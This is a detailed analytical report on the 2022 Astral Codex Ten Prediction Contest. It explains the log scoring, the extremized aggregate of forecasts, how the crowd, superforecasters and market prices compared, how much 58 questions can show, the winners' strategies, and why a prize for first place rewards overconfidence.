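# Results of the 2022 Astral Codex Ten Prediction Contest

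## The contest in early 2022: questions, rules, scoring and the combined forecast

The 2022 Astral Codex Ten Prediction Contest was a public competition to forecast events in 2022. Early that year, 508 people gave probabilities for about 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Dow Jones index would end the year above 35,000 or whether Emmanuel Macron would win re-election in France. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, hosted the contest. Sam Marks, a mathematics graduate student at Harvard, ran it with Eric Neyman, a graduate student at Columbia who studies how to elicit and combine forecasts. They scored every entry after the year ended, and Alexander published the results in January 2023.

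The contest grew out of the list of predictions that Alexander makes every year and grades a year later, a series that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) traces back to 2014. In *Mantic Monday* (2021), the post with his list for 2021, he said he made predictions to calibrate his sense of how much he knows, and disclaimed any expertise on the topics. Other people had started to join in by then. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who also blogs about forecasting, put his own probability on each item in the 2021 list, and a forecaster who writes as SimonM scored both men against market prices. The comparison was uneven because Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's numbers before choosing his own. Marks liked the idea and ran a small contest for a few friends, then asked Alexander whether his readers might want one too.

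In *Who Predicted 2022?* (Alexander, 2023), Alexander wrote that he wanted to replicate earlier findings about prediction as well as to find good predictors. Philip Tetlock's team had reported that some people, whom they named superforecasters, repeatedly forecast surprisingly well. The "wisdom of crowds" is the claim that an average of many ordinary people's guesses is at least as good as an expert's. If markets are efficient, a prediction market should also beat individuals. People in such a market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. The economist Hanson (2007) wrote in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that, in practice, scoring rules get good estimates from individuals and betting markets get good consensus estimates from groups. A contest that scored individuals and markets on the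 same questions could compare them.

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, had barely launched when the contest opened, and Alexander gave it only a 30% chance of still being active at the end of the year. Most of the market prices that Marks collected for comparison came from Manifold. Metaculus has no trading; its users submit probabilities and the site combines them. The 2022 results did not rank Metaculus, which became an official partner only with Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022).

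### Where the questions came from

Alexander's own list, in *Predictions For 2022* (Alexander, 2022), had 92 numbered items. The contest left out the 55 that concerned his friends, private life, medical practice or blog. It drew on the sections about the United States and the world, economics and technology, COVID, and prediction markets. It kept one item of a more personal kind, on whether most people Alexander saw in his local grocery store on 31 December would be wearing masks.

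The remaining questions came from journalists. Some were from *22 things we think will happen in 2022* (Matthews, Piper and Samuel, 2022), published in Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Others were from a list of 30 predictions by Matt Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring. Alexander went through both lists and either kept each probability or changed it. He lowered the chance of the film *Belfast* winning Best Picture from 55% to 30%, because the Vox writers had mentioned that the probability on betting markets was 30%. He raised the chance that at least one country would have less than 10% of its people vaccinated by November from 70% to 95%. He kept most of Yglesias's probabilities because he thought Yglesias understood the questions better than he did.

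The number of questions differs slightly between sources. Marks's invitation gives 74 events and Alexander's results post gives 71, while the spreadsheet of scores has 70 rows, three of them blank. One blank row is Macron's re-election, which was on both the Vox and Yglesias lists and needed scoring only once. The overlap between questions matters more than the exact count. Entrants had to predict whether inflation would stay below 5% and whether it would stay below 3%, whether the Dow would pass 35,000 and whether it would pass 37,500, and whether the Democrats would lose both houses of Congress, whether they would lose at least two Senate seats, and whether they would lose fewer than six. Someone who misjudged inflation or the midterm elections got several questions wrong, so the 70 questions amount to considerably fewer than 70 separate tests.

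### The rules

Entries closed at noon Pacific time on 14 February 2022, ten days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Entrants could spend at most five minutes researching each question and could not look at prediction markets. Alexander had set himself the same limits. People entered through an online form, so both limits depended on their honesty. The prize was a free subscription to the blog and a mention in one of Alexander's open threads, which he called eternal glory. Marks promised that he and Neyman would not trade on the submissions before releasing them, and that they would hold back the full data for at least a month to avoid disturbing the markets.

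The form printed Alexander's probability beside every question, along with the Vox or Yglesias figure where there was one, and told entrants that they were free to use these numbers. If an entrant left a question blank, the organisers filled in Alexander's number. This let people enter without knowing about every topic, such as charter cities in Honduras, but it also means that the 508 entries were not 508 independent opinions. On the question of Manifold's survival, for example, many entries have exactly the score that Alexander's 30% earned. Some of those entrants may have thought about the question and agreed with him, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which of them left it blank.

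Alexander later pointed out that he was at a disadvantage because he went first and everyone else could see his answers. The organisers changed the rules for the following year.

### Calibration and the log score

People who publish yearly predictions usually grade themselves on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 60% of the things she rates at 60% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. In the contest invitation, Marks used a basketball example to show why calibration is not enough. Suppose someone picks a team at random in every game of the season and gives it a 50% chance of winning. About half of those teams will win, so the calibration will be close to perfect, perhaps better than that of FiveThirtyEight's statistical model. Yet the forecasts lack what Marks called informativeness, and are useless because they never distinguish a strong team from a weak one.

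The contest used the log score, which measures calibration and informativeness together. If an entrant assigns probability p to an event, the penalty is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Penalties add up over the questions, and the lowest total wins.

Alexander, for example, gave SpaceX's Starship rocket a 90% chance of reaching orbit in 2022. It did not, and he had given that outcome 10%, so his penalty was −ln(0.10) = 2.30. If Starship had reached orbit, his penalty would have been 0.11. An entrant who answered 50% would have received a penalty of 0.69 in either case.

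| Probability given to what happened | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1.61 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| 1% | 4.61 |

Raising a forecast from 50% to 90% reduces the penalty by 0.59 if the event happens and increases it by 1.61 if it does not. Forecasting 90% on a series of questions therefore scores better than forecasting 50% on all of them only if more than about 73% of the events happen. *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, notes that the log score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The largest single penalty in the contest's spreadsheet is 4.61, which corresponds to a forecast of 1% for something that then happened and equals the total penalty for answering 50% on between six and seven questions. A forecast of 0% for something that happened would receive an infinite penalty.

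The reason for using a logarithm is that entrants minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an entrant believes an event has probability p but reports q. Her expected penalty is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p. If she believes 80%, her expected penalty is 0.50 if she reports 80% and 0.64 if she reports 95%. Rules with this property are called proper, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes them as standard because they give forecasters no incentive to lie about what they believe. The argument assumes that entrants care about their expected score, but *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a competition for a single prize distorts the incentive.

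### The adjusted aggregate

Each question drew several hundred forecasts, and the obvious way to combine them is a simple average of the probabilities. Marks and Neyman also prepared a more elaborate combination, the adjusted aggregate. Alexander released it on 21 March 2022 in *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (Alexander, 2022), with Neyman's explanation of how it worked. The adjusted aggregate differs from the simple average in three ways.

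The adjusted aggregate first takes the geometric mean of everyone's odds, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 99% is odds of 99. If one forecaster gives 50% and another gives 99%, the simple average is 74.5%. The geometric mean of their odds is the square root of 99, a little under 10, which corresponds to a probability of 91%.

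*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches each proper scoring rule with a pooling method. It matches the log score with the average of log odds, and the older quadratic score with the simple average of probabilities. For the two forecasters above, averaging the log odds gives a forecast of 91%, whose penalty is 0.26 below the average of their two penalties whether or not the event happens. The simple average of 74.5% has a penalty 1.28 below their average if the event does not happen, but only 0.06 below it if the event does. Averaging the log odds therefore guarantees the larger gain in the worse case. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, also by Neyman and Roughgarden, calls this method "in a certain sense the optimal choice" for log loss. The qualification is fair, since a good worst case does not ensure the best result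 on a particular list of questions.

The method also gives a lot of weight to very confident entrants. On whether the Democrats would lose at least two Senate seats, Alexander said 80% and the simple average was 81%, but the adjusted aggregate was 87%. The next step, extremizing, would have raised 81% only to about 82%. The rest of the increase probably came from entrants who had answered 95% or 99%. The Democrats did not lose two seats, and the adjusted aggregate received a penalty of 2.04, compared with 1.67 for the simple average.

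The second departure is extremizing, which means pushing the pooled forecast further from a starting probability. The usual argument for it concerns shared information. If every forecaster starts from the same public knowledge and adds a little private knowledge, an average counts the public part in full and dilutes each private part. The cure is to take the distance between the starting point and the average, and stretch it. In this contest there was an unusually clear candidate for the starting point, because every entrant had seen Alexander's forecast. Write s for his probability, g for the crowd's pooled forecast, d for the stretching factor, and logit for the logarithm of the odds. Then

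logit(result) = logit(s) + d × [logit(g) − logit(s)].

With d = 1 nothing changes. With d above 1 the result moves past g, away from Alexander.

This made the most visible difference on the question of whether inflation for the year would be under 3%. Alexander said 80%, the simple average was 51%, and the adjusted aggregate was 35%. The formula roughly reproduces the 35% if 51% stands in for g, whose exact value would require the geometric mean of the odds. The logit of 80% is 1.39 and the logit of 51% is 0.04, so the crowd was 1.35 below Alexander. Multiplying that gap by 1.55, the factor Neyman started from, gives 2.09, and subtracting this from 1.39 gives −0.70, or 33%. The crowd was evenly split, but the procedure rated low inflation unlikely, on the reasoning that a crowd that had seen Alexander's 80% and still came out at 51% must have had reasons to go lower. Inflation was well above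 3%, and the penalties were 1.61 for Alexander, 0.71 for the simple average and 0.43 for the adjusted aggregate.

The factor of 1.55 came from Metaculus data. Across 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, stretching the average log odds by 1.55 lowered the mean log penalty from 0.370 to 0.350. This gain is modest, and the factor was chosen after the answers were known. On a similar set of 847 questions, a factor of 2.5 was too large and raised the penalty from 0.370 to 0.386. The best factor for Metaculus may not be the best one for the contest, because the Metaculus calculation stretched forecasts away from 50%, while Neyman and Marks stretched them away from Alexander's.

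*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect extremizing to work. In one example, each of k experts privately sees one number, drawn at random around a known mean, and all of them forecast the sum of the k numbers. Each expert assumes the mean for the numbers he can't see, so his forecast differs from the starting estimate only by his own number's deviation from the mean. The average forecast therefore captures 1/k of the total deviation, and the right correction is to multiply its distance from the starting estimate by k. If all the experts see the same number instead, each already has all the available information, and the right factor is 1. An aggregator who can't tell which situation applies has to choose a factor in between. The paper shows that, if each extra expert's information adds less and less, averaging the forecasts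 and then extremizing by a suitable constant factor gives a better worst-case guarantee than averaging alone. That constant approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

How much this supports the contest's method is debatable. The theorem concerns estimates of quantities such as GDP growth, measured by squared error, so applying it to log odds is an extrapolation. Its guarantees also become very weak in a large crowd. With seven experts, averaging secures at least 25% of the improvement open to someone who knew everything, and extremizing secures at least 31%. With 508, both figures are roughly 0.5% or less. The theory therefore gives a reason to extremize the average and a rough idea of how far, but only data can justify a particular factor. Neyman has taken the same view.

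The contest's rules provide a more practical reason to extremize. Each blank answer was filled in with s, which pulled g towards s. If a share b of the entries on a question were filled in this way, the distance between g and s, measured in log odds, is (1 − b) times what it would be among the remaining entrants. A factor of 1.55 exactly cancels this when b is about 35%. So when a third of the entrants skipped a question, extremizing does little more than recover the opinion of those who answered. The case for extremizing depends on the argument about shared information when nearly everyone answered.

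Neyman's last adjustment was to stretch less when forecasters agreed. He reasoned that people who agree are probably relying on the same information, and in the extreme case should count as one forecaster. He knew of nothing written on the idea and called his method for the spreadsheet ad hoc. This adjustment may explain why the published inflation figure is 35% while the formula gives 33%, but using 51% in place of the true g could also explain the gap.

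Alexander promised recognition and a prize to any reader who could produce a more accurate aggregate from the same data. Neyman welcomed the challenge but advised people to hide the wording of the questions from themselves and work only from the numbers. Russia had already invaded Ukraine, and people who could see the questions could easily, if unintentionally, choose a method that gave the invasion a high probability. He also warned that luck would largely decide which method won. Most reasonable methods give similar numbers, and the list of questions was short, so a method better than his had a decent chance of scoring worse, and vice versa. In the final ranking, the adjusted aggregate and the simple average were one percentile apart.

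## The ranking published in January 2023: crowd, superforecasters and markets

While entries were still open, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Two Small Corrections And Updates* that the organisers planned to compare aggregates of his readers' forecasts with various prediction markets. The results he published on Astral Codex Ten (2023) added superforecasters to the comparison.

The percentiles in the table come from Alexander, and the penalties come from the spreadsheet of scores. Both cover only the questions for which Marks had found a market price (the market subset). The last column converts each total penalty into the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes, which makes the size of the differences easier to see.

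| Forecast | Total penalty | Percentile | Typical probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 40.21 | 11th | 50% |
| Mean of the entrants' penalties | 35.71 | not published | 54% |
| Median superforecaster | not published | 84th | not published |
| Simple average of all entrants | 31.95 | 84th | 58% |
| Adjusted aggregate | 31.77 | 85th | 58% |
| Average of the 12 superforecasters | 29.71 | 97th | 60% |
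| Market baseline | 26.59 | 99.5th | 63% |
| Best individual | 25.68 | first of 508 | 64% |

The percentiles make the gaps look larger than they are. The typical probability is only five or six percentage points higher for the market baseline than for the simple average, but so many entrants had similar scores that this was enough to pass about 15% of them. The mean penalty of 35.71 is also worse than the ordinary entrant's, and would rank at only about the 34th percentile, because a few people did extremely badly and raised the mean. One of them had a penalty above 72.

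The median superforecaster among the 12 who took part outscored 84% of the other entrants. The organisers also averaged the 12 superforecasters' probabilities on each question and scored the result as one forecast, which placed at the 97th percentile. When Alexander wrote that the crowd equalled superforecaster performance, he was comparing the crowd's simple average with the median superforecaster; the superforecasters' average did better than both.

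Under the log score, the penalty for an average forecast can never exceed the average of the individual penalties, so the crowd was certain to do at least as well as the mean of its members' scores. The mathematics did not guarantee that it would beat 84% of its members, so only that result is evidence for the wisdom of crowds.

The organisers did not rank a forecast made from the crowd's median probability on each question, so the results can't show whether the median would have beaten the mean. They also did not rank Metaculus. In *Mantic Monday 3/21/22*, Alexander complained that there was no easy way to compare Metaculus with a market such as Polymarket, because the two sites asked such different questions.

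### How many questions, and how the question-writers did

According to Alexander, the comparison used 61 of the 71 questions, but the scores and the spreadsheet both suggest 58. Dividing 40.21 by ln 2, the penalty for answering 50% on one question, gives 58. In the spreadsheet, 67 rows have scores, and 58 of those have a market price. The figure of 61 may include the three rows that the organisers left unscored.

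Alexander finished at the 54th percentile. In the spreadsheet, he is at the 51st on all 67 scored questions and the 49th on the market subset, perhaps because the organisers changed how some questions resolved. He also scored Yglesias and Future Perfect, who had not entered the contest, on the questions each had answered, and placed them at the 46th and 17th percentiles respectively. He described these two figures as a quick calculation he had not double-checked.

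Future Perfect's low rank is at least plausible. Its published probabilities on its 17 scored questions give a total penalty of about 12.1, slightly worse than the 11.8 for answering 50% throughout. A quarter of Future Perfect's penalty comes from a single forecast, a 95% chance that the Democrats would lose their majorities in both the House and the Senate, but they kept the Senate. Alexander, who could see Future Perfect's numbers when he chose his own, had a penalty of about 10.5 on the same questions.

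### Where the market prices came from

Marks found it harder than he had expected to get a market price for every question. He could not take every price straight from Manifold and had to improvise some, and he warned that his data might contain errors. On whether unemployment would be below 5% in December, the five people who had bet on Manifold put the chance at 49%. Kalshi, a regulated real-money exchange in the United States, had only a related market, which gave a 92% chance that unemployment would never go above 6%. Marks turned this into an 80% chance of staying below 5% and combined it with the Manifold price to get 73%. When a reader questioned the method, he called it silly and ad hoc but thought relying on five bettors would be worse. Unemployment did stay below 5%, so the improvised figure has a penalty of 0.31, compared with 0.71 for the Manifold price alone.

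Marks found no market on whether the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates more than three times. SimonM, the forecaster who had scored the 2021 predictions against markets, suggested a probability of about 84% based on options on interest-rate futures, and Marks used that. The "market" in the ranking therefore combines prices from several places with some human judgment. Alexander did not say whether any of the prices from outside Manifold were Metaculus forecasts.

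In March 2022, before the outcomes were known, Alexander had little confidence in this baseline. He wrote that most of the Manifold markets had only one or two bets and were "wildly off everyone else's guesses", and he did not expect a fair test of anything. The same post gives an example of how a market with few traders can go wrong. Insight Prediction, a new real-money site, had a market on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and its price was only 78% on the eve of the invasion. The site's founder, Douglas Campbell, explained that one large trader had bought the vast majority of the "No" shares, and possibly all of them by the end.

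The baseline that Alexander had dismissed then beat 506 of the 508 entrants.

### Why the market baseline did so well

Alexander still thought the comparison was unfair, but now because it favoured the markets. The five-minute limit on research applied to entrants but not to traders. The markets might have won only because traders did more research.

Marks and Neyman objected that the markets had a handicap too, since most were Manifold markets with fewer than ten participants. Their own explanation was self-selection. People bet on a question when they think they know something about it, whereas the contest encouraged everyone to answer every question. Entrants could leave a question blank, but most did not, and under Marks's rules even a blank counted as a forecast.

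The results on individual questions help a little in choosing between these explanations. The market baseline had a lower penalty than the simple average on 35 of the 58 questions and a higher one on 20, with three ties. The table lists the questions that mattered most. Its probabilities are calculated from rounded penalties, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Question | Happened? | Market | Simple average | Market's gain |
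|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats lose at least two Senate seats | No | 53% | 81% | +0.91 |
| Manifold still active at the end of the year | Yes | 91% | 37% | +0.90 |
| Dow above 35,000 | No | 54% | 80% | +0.83 |
| Democrats lose both House and Senate | No | 73% | 86% | +0.64 |
| Google widely allows remote work | No | 14% | 52% | +0.59 |
| Inflation below 5% | No | 45% | 68% | +0.55 |
| Ethereum worth more than 0.05 bitcoin | Yes | 36% | 84% | −0.84 |
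| Starship reaches orbit | No | 94% | 84% | −0.95 |

The results give some support to both explanations. The five questions on inflation, the Dow and the Federal Reserve account for 2.4 points of the market's 5.4-point lead. Extra research time would help on topics like these, because a trader with an hour to spare could consult economic forecasts or the prices of financial options, as SimonM did. Self-selection would also help, because someone who already followed the options market would be more likely than most to bet. The spreadsheet can't separate the two effects.

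If the price for the question about Manifold's survival came from Manifold itself, it was probably biased upwards, because traders who bet that the site would close could win only play money they could no longer use. Manifold survived, so any such bias would have helped the market's score. Without this question, the market's lead over the simple average shrinks from 5.4 to 4.5.

Neither side of the dispute mentioned that entrants, unlike traders, could see Alexander's probabilities as they answered. The crowd did badly on several questions where he had also done badly. He gave 90% to the Dow being above 35,000, while the crowd averaged 80% and the market price was 54%. For inflation below 5%, the three figures were 90%, 68% and 45%, and for inflation below 3% they were 80%, 51% and 29%. On Manifold's survival, he said 30%, the crowd 37% and the market 91%. In each case the crowd's average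 was between Alexander's number and the market's, but still far from the market's. Traders may also have read his list, which was public, but they did not bet on a form that showed his answers. Part of the market's advantage may therefore come from the contest's design, in which case the advantage would have been smaller if the entrants had forecast independently.

The market's losses look more like what Alexander had feared in March. One or two careless bets could have produced its price of 36% on Ethereum, when several hundred people averaged 84%. Everyone got the Starship question wrong, but the market did so with the most confidence, and its penalty of 2.81 on that question is more than a tenth of its total.

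### Why the adjusted aggregate gained so little

Neyman's adjustments improved on the simple average by only 0.18 points. They lowered the penalty on 40 of the 58 questions and raised it on 17, but the gains were small and some of the losses were large. The gains total 2.3 points and the losses 2.1.

Extremizing away from Alexander's number improves the score when the crowd is right to disagree with him. This happened on the two inflation questions, where it improved the score by 0.49. On the four midterm questions it worsened the score by 0.72, because the crowd was already too confident of Republican gains and the adjustments increased that confidence. It also worsened the score by 0.69 on two questions about new COVID variants. The crowd thought new variants were more likely than Alexander did, and the adjustments raised the crowd's probabilities further, but no such variant arrived.

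On all 67 scored questions, the adjusted aggregate looks somewhat better than the simple average, with a penalty of 34.80 (88th percentile) against 35.29 (84th percentile). The gap changes this much when nine questions are added, which supports Neyman's warning about luck and is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the gap.

### How much 58 questions can show

The organisers published no margin of error for the ranking. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the spreadsheet.

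The differences between the simple average's penalty and the market's on each of the 58 questions add up to 5.4 and have a standard deviation of 0.34. If the questions were independent, the standard error of the total would be 0.34 times the square root of 58, or about 2.6. The other two comparisons use the same method.

| Comparison | Lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
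| Market over simple average | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Market over superforecasters' average | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Superforecasters' average over simple average | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

If two forecasters were equally good, a gap of 2.1 standard errors or more would appear about one time in 27, so there is reasonable evidence that the market prices were better than the simple average. A gap of 1.2 or more would appear between one time in four and one time in five, so the contest doesn't show whether the market was better than the superforecasters' average.

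Even these figures are too optimistic, because many of the questions overlapped. For example, the market's gains on the two inflation questions and the two Dow questions were largely a single success. One rough correction is to group questions with an obvious common cause, such as those on the midterms or those on inflation, the Dow and interest rates, and treat each group as one observation. With nine such groups, the standard error of the market's lead over the simple average rises from 2.6 to about 3.1, and the lead falls to 1.7 standard errors. A different grouping would give a somewhat different number.

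The superforecasters' 2.2-point lead over the crowd is just as concentrated, with 1.8 points coming from the four midterm questions and the two on new variants. The superforecasters were right to be less confident than the crowd that the Democrats would do badly and that a new variant would spread. These successes could reflect a general habit of avoiding overconfidence, or two good calls in one year. They did less well in the next contest, where the median superforecaster placed at the 70th percentile, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*.

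Elections are an especially clear example of correlated questions. First Sigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* discusses a website that averages several prediction markets. Because the races in one election cycle are highly correlated, the author expected the average to score roughly in the middle of the markets it combined, and it did. Averaging helps most when forecasters make their mistakes on different questions, but if one national swing decides most of the races, the forecasters who leaned the right way score better on nearly all of them.

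Having 508 entrants does not make up for the short list of questions, because a larger crowd reduces a different kind of uncertainty. With 508 people, the crowd's average forecast on the Senate question is known quite precisely, and another 5,000 similar people would probably have left it close to 81%. But there was only one Senate election, and every entrant was scored on the same result, so adding entrants would not have made the ranking less dependent on that result. If the Democrats had lost two Senate seats, they would have lost both houses as well, two questions would have resolved the other way, and the market's lead over the simple average would have been 3.2 instead of 5.4. If the Dow had also finished just above 35,000, the lead would have been 2.0.

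The same problem affects Alexander's comparison of demographic groups, which found almost no differences. Liberals and older people had better raw scores, but Neyman argued that a few terrible entries were distorting those, and the effects disappeared when the organisers compared percentile ranks. Users of LessWrong, a forum that tries to teach a prediction-focused kind of rationality, did not do significantly better than anyone else, which disappointed Alexander. The exception was the 14 people who reported an IQ above 150, who did almost as well as the superforecasters. A reply under *Crosspost ACX 2022 Prediction Contest Results* (2023) gives a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that 14 people no more skilled than the rest would do this well only once in 5,000 tries. Alexander cautioned that the result depended on where he put the cutoff and that self-reported IQs are unreliable. The p-value also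 takes the events of 2022 as given, so while it is good evidence that these people did unusually well on this list of questions, it is much weaker evidence that they would do so on another.

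## The winners, their methods and the part played by luck

Alexander planned to give prizes to the top five entrants but gave them to seven. After he had emailed the winners, an entrant pointed out that the organisers had resolved three questions incorrectly. The corrections did not affect first or second place but changed third, fourth and fifth, so Alexander gave prizes to everyone who had reached the top five under either set of resolutions. The prizes depended on all the questions, including those with no market price.

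### The three disputed questions

Two of the disputed questions came from Yglesias and one from Future Perfect. The original forecast for each was 70%, and Alexander had kept all three unchanged in *Predictions For 2022*.

One question was whether Nancy Pelosi would announce her retirement. In 2022 she announced that she would step down as leader of the House Democrats, but not that she would leave Congress. Yglesias counted his forecast as correct, while Alexander ruled in the results on Astral Codex Ten that the question was false as written. Yglesias's reading was partly excusable, because the wording in Slow Boring's *Predictions are hard* (2021) was only "Nancy Pelosi announces retirement plans", with no mention of which job she would retire from.

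Another question was whether the Biden administration would set the social cost of carbon, the government's estimate of the economic damage from emitting one ton of carbon dioxide, at $100 or more. The administration was using an interim figure of $51, and the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed $190, but the final decision was still pending in December. Future Perfect marked its forecast "partially right" in Walsh's *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (2022). Alexander resolved the contest question as false because a proposal is not a decision. Metaculus had asked its users for the figure in *What will be the Biden Administration's social cost of 1 ton* (2021), and resolved it as ambiguous.

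The remaining question was whether a cabinet-level official would resign. The organisers first answered no, but the answer should have been yes because Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, had resigned, and his post technically had cabinet rank.

Reversing a resolution changes an entrant's total penalty by the logarithm of the odds she gave, which is 0.85 points for a forecast of 70%, 2.94 for 95% and 4.60 for 99%. The Pelosi and cabinet corrections went in opposite directions, so they cancelled out for anyone who had left both questions at Alexander's 70%. Someone who had given Pelosi's retirement 95% lost 2.94 points, more than the gap between the crowd's simple average and the superforecasters' average. Alexander saw some people move a few places in the rankings and a few very confident ones move a few dozen.

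### Who won

| Place | Entrant | Forecasting background | Method, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Ryan Kupyn | Forecasting researcher at Amazon | Bet on a Russian invasion and its economic effects |
| 2nd | Thomas S. | None, apart from occasional trades on prediction markets | Not given |
| 3rd | PPV | None, but trades occasionally | Corrected for recency bias and skipped many questions |
| 3rd | Skerry | Good Judgment Project and a little prediction-market trading | Gave extra weight to "no change" |
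| 4th | Andreas H. | Not given | Not given |
| 4th | Johan Kjeldgaard-Pedersen | Runs an office of a consulting firm that offers forecasting | Tried to understand each system as a whole; read one liberal and one conservative news outlet |
| 5th | Haakon Riekeles | None, apart from bets on elections | Checked how numbers had been produced; thought people overrate whatever is in the news |

Alexander also named some notable entrants who finished just below the prizes. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, came 7th. Zach Stein-Perlman, a forecaster at the research nonprofit AI Impacts, came 8th, and Peter Wildeford, one of the top forecasters on Metaculus, came 20th. Mowshowitz came 54th, at about the 89th percentile.

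Alexander chose these names because they had done well, and he did not list the experienced forecasters who had done badly, so the names are weak evidence that experienced forecasters do well in general. The superforecasters are better evidence, since they had earned the label before the contest started, and their median was at the 84th percentile. Three of the seven prizewinners said they had never done any forecasting.

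### What the winners did

Kupyn said he had tried to maximise his chance of coming first, not the accuracy of each answer. His rule of thumb was to divide the probability that a set of forecasts would be accurate by the number of competitors likely to submit something similar. He compared this to a Keynesian beauty contest in reverse. In Keynes's version, people win by choosing the face they expect everyone else to choose, whereas Kupyn looked for outcomes that were more likely than other people realised.

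Kupyn chose to bet on a Russian invasion of Ukraine. Alexander had given a 60% chance that Russia would not invade, and Kupyn thought people were underrating the danger. He also expected an invasion to push inflation and asset prices, including cryptocurrencies, far from the consensus, so he gave those outcomes higher probabilities than he would have given them in isolation. He thought his entry would have done much worse than average if Russia had not invaded, but he didn't mind because, in his view, "last place was no worse than second".

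Such a bet lowers an entrant's expected score, as an invented example shows. Suppose she thinks an invasion has a 50% chance, and that each of four economic outcomes has a 90% chance if it happens and a 30% chance if it does not. Her honest forecast for each outcome is 60%. If she reports 90% on all four instead, her total improves by an expected 0.9 points if Russia invades and worsens by an expected 3.4 points if it does not. On average she loses 1.2 points. But a gain of 0.9 points matters a great deal near the top, because it equals the gap between the best individual's score and the market baseline, which only two entrants beat.

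Kupyn may also have been partly right for the wrong reason. The Federal Reserve had predicted 2.7% inflation for 2022 on its preferred measure, but the average over the first three quarters was 4.97%. Dylan Matthews, explaining his own failed inflation forecast in Walsh, blamed too much money for what the economy could produce. If that was the main cause of the inflation, a forecast of high inflation would have scored well even without a war. Kupyn named luck as one of his advantages. A few days before entering, he happened to talk to some people from the Philippines who were surprisingly enthusiastic about Bongbong Marcos, who later won the presidency.

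Skerry did almost the opposite. He thought he had put more weight than most on business as usual, and that 2022 had been less dramatic than people expected, with big surprises deciding at most three of the questions. Future Perfect made the mistake he avoided when Sigal Samuel gave a 75% chance that the World Health Organization would name another COVID variant of concern, reasoning that it had named five within the previous year. It named none in 2022. Both strategies could succeed because it helped to expect upheaval in the economy but continuity with COVID.

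PPV stayed close to the listed forecasts when in doubt, corrected for what he saw as a lot of recency bias, and skipped every question on which he expected to be average or worse. Under Marks's rules, a skipped question was scored using Alexander's forecast, so anyone who left the question about the Dow being above 35,000 blank received Alexander's 90% and a penalty of 2.30. Alexander finished near the middle of the field, so PPV's result on the skipped questions was roughly average, and he must have gained nearly all of his lead on the ones he answered.

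These accounts explain how the winners think, but they are weak evidence that the methods work, because Alexander asked only the winners for advice. Someone who bet just as boldly on peace in Ukraine and a rising stock market may have reasoned equally well and finished near the bottom.

### Why a prize for first place rewards overconfidence

Stein-Perlman said when he entered that he was being overconfident on purpose. The organisers had written on the entry form that there was no strategic advantage in giving anything but honest predictions, and he replied in the space for a pseudonym that this was "totally false". Because Alexander had promised the winner eternal glory, he cared only about his chance of doing very well, not about his expected score. He offered to let the organisers exclude him from their analysis.

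He was right about the incentive. An honest forecast gives the best expected log score, but a first-place prize rewards only finishing first. Suppose there is one question, all 508 entrants believe the event has a 60% chance, and all but one report 60%. If the remaining entrant also reports 60%, her expected penalty is 0.67 and she ties with everyone else, for a 1-in-508 share of first place. If she reports 99%, her expected penalty rises to 1.85, but she has a 60% chance of winning outright.

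In this example, reporting 61% would win just as often as reporting 99% and would barely lower her expected score. But other people can work this out too. If some of them report 61%, she needs to report 62%, and so on. Once most of the field has moved to 99%, the best choice is to report something lower and win the 40% of the time that the event doesn't happen. Kupyn's rule therefore accounts for how many competitors are making similar forecasts.

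In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their score should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and one who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. They also describe how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

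Exaggerating on some questions is a better plan than exaggerating on all of them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten considered a contest to predict coin flips and estimated that players should call about log₂(P) of the flips with certainty, where P is the number of players, and answer 50% on most of the rest. For 508 players, that is nine flips. The chance of calling all nine correctly is 1 in 512, so about one player would do so. Kupyn's entry was somewhat similar, with a bold bet on one group of related questions.

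The organisers could have removed the incentive to misreport forecasts by choosing the winner with a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. In the lottery they propose, an entrant's chance of winning depends on her score minus the average score of her rivals. This would have suited the 2022 contest badly, because even a perfect forecaster would almost certainly have lost. If scores run from 0 to 1, the difference is at most 1, and converting the differences into chances that add up to 100% gives nobody more than 2 chances in 508.

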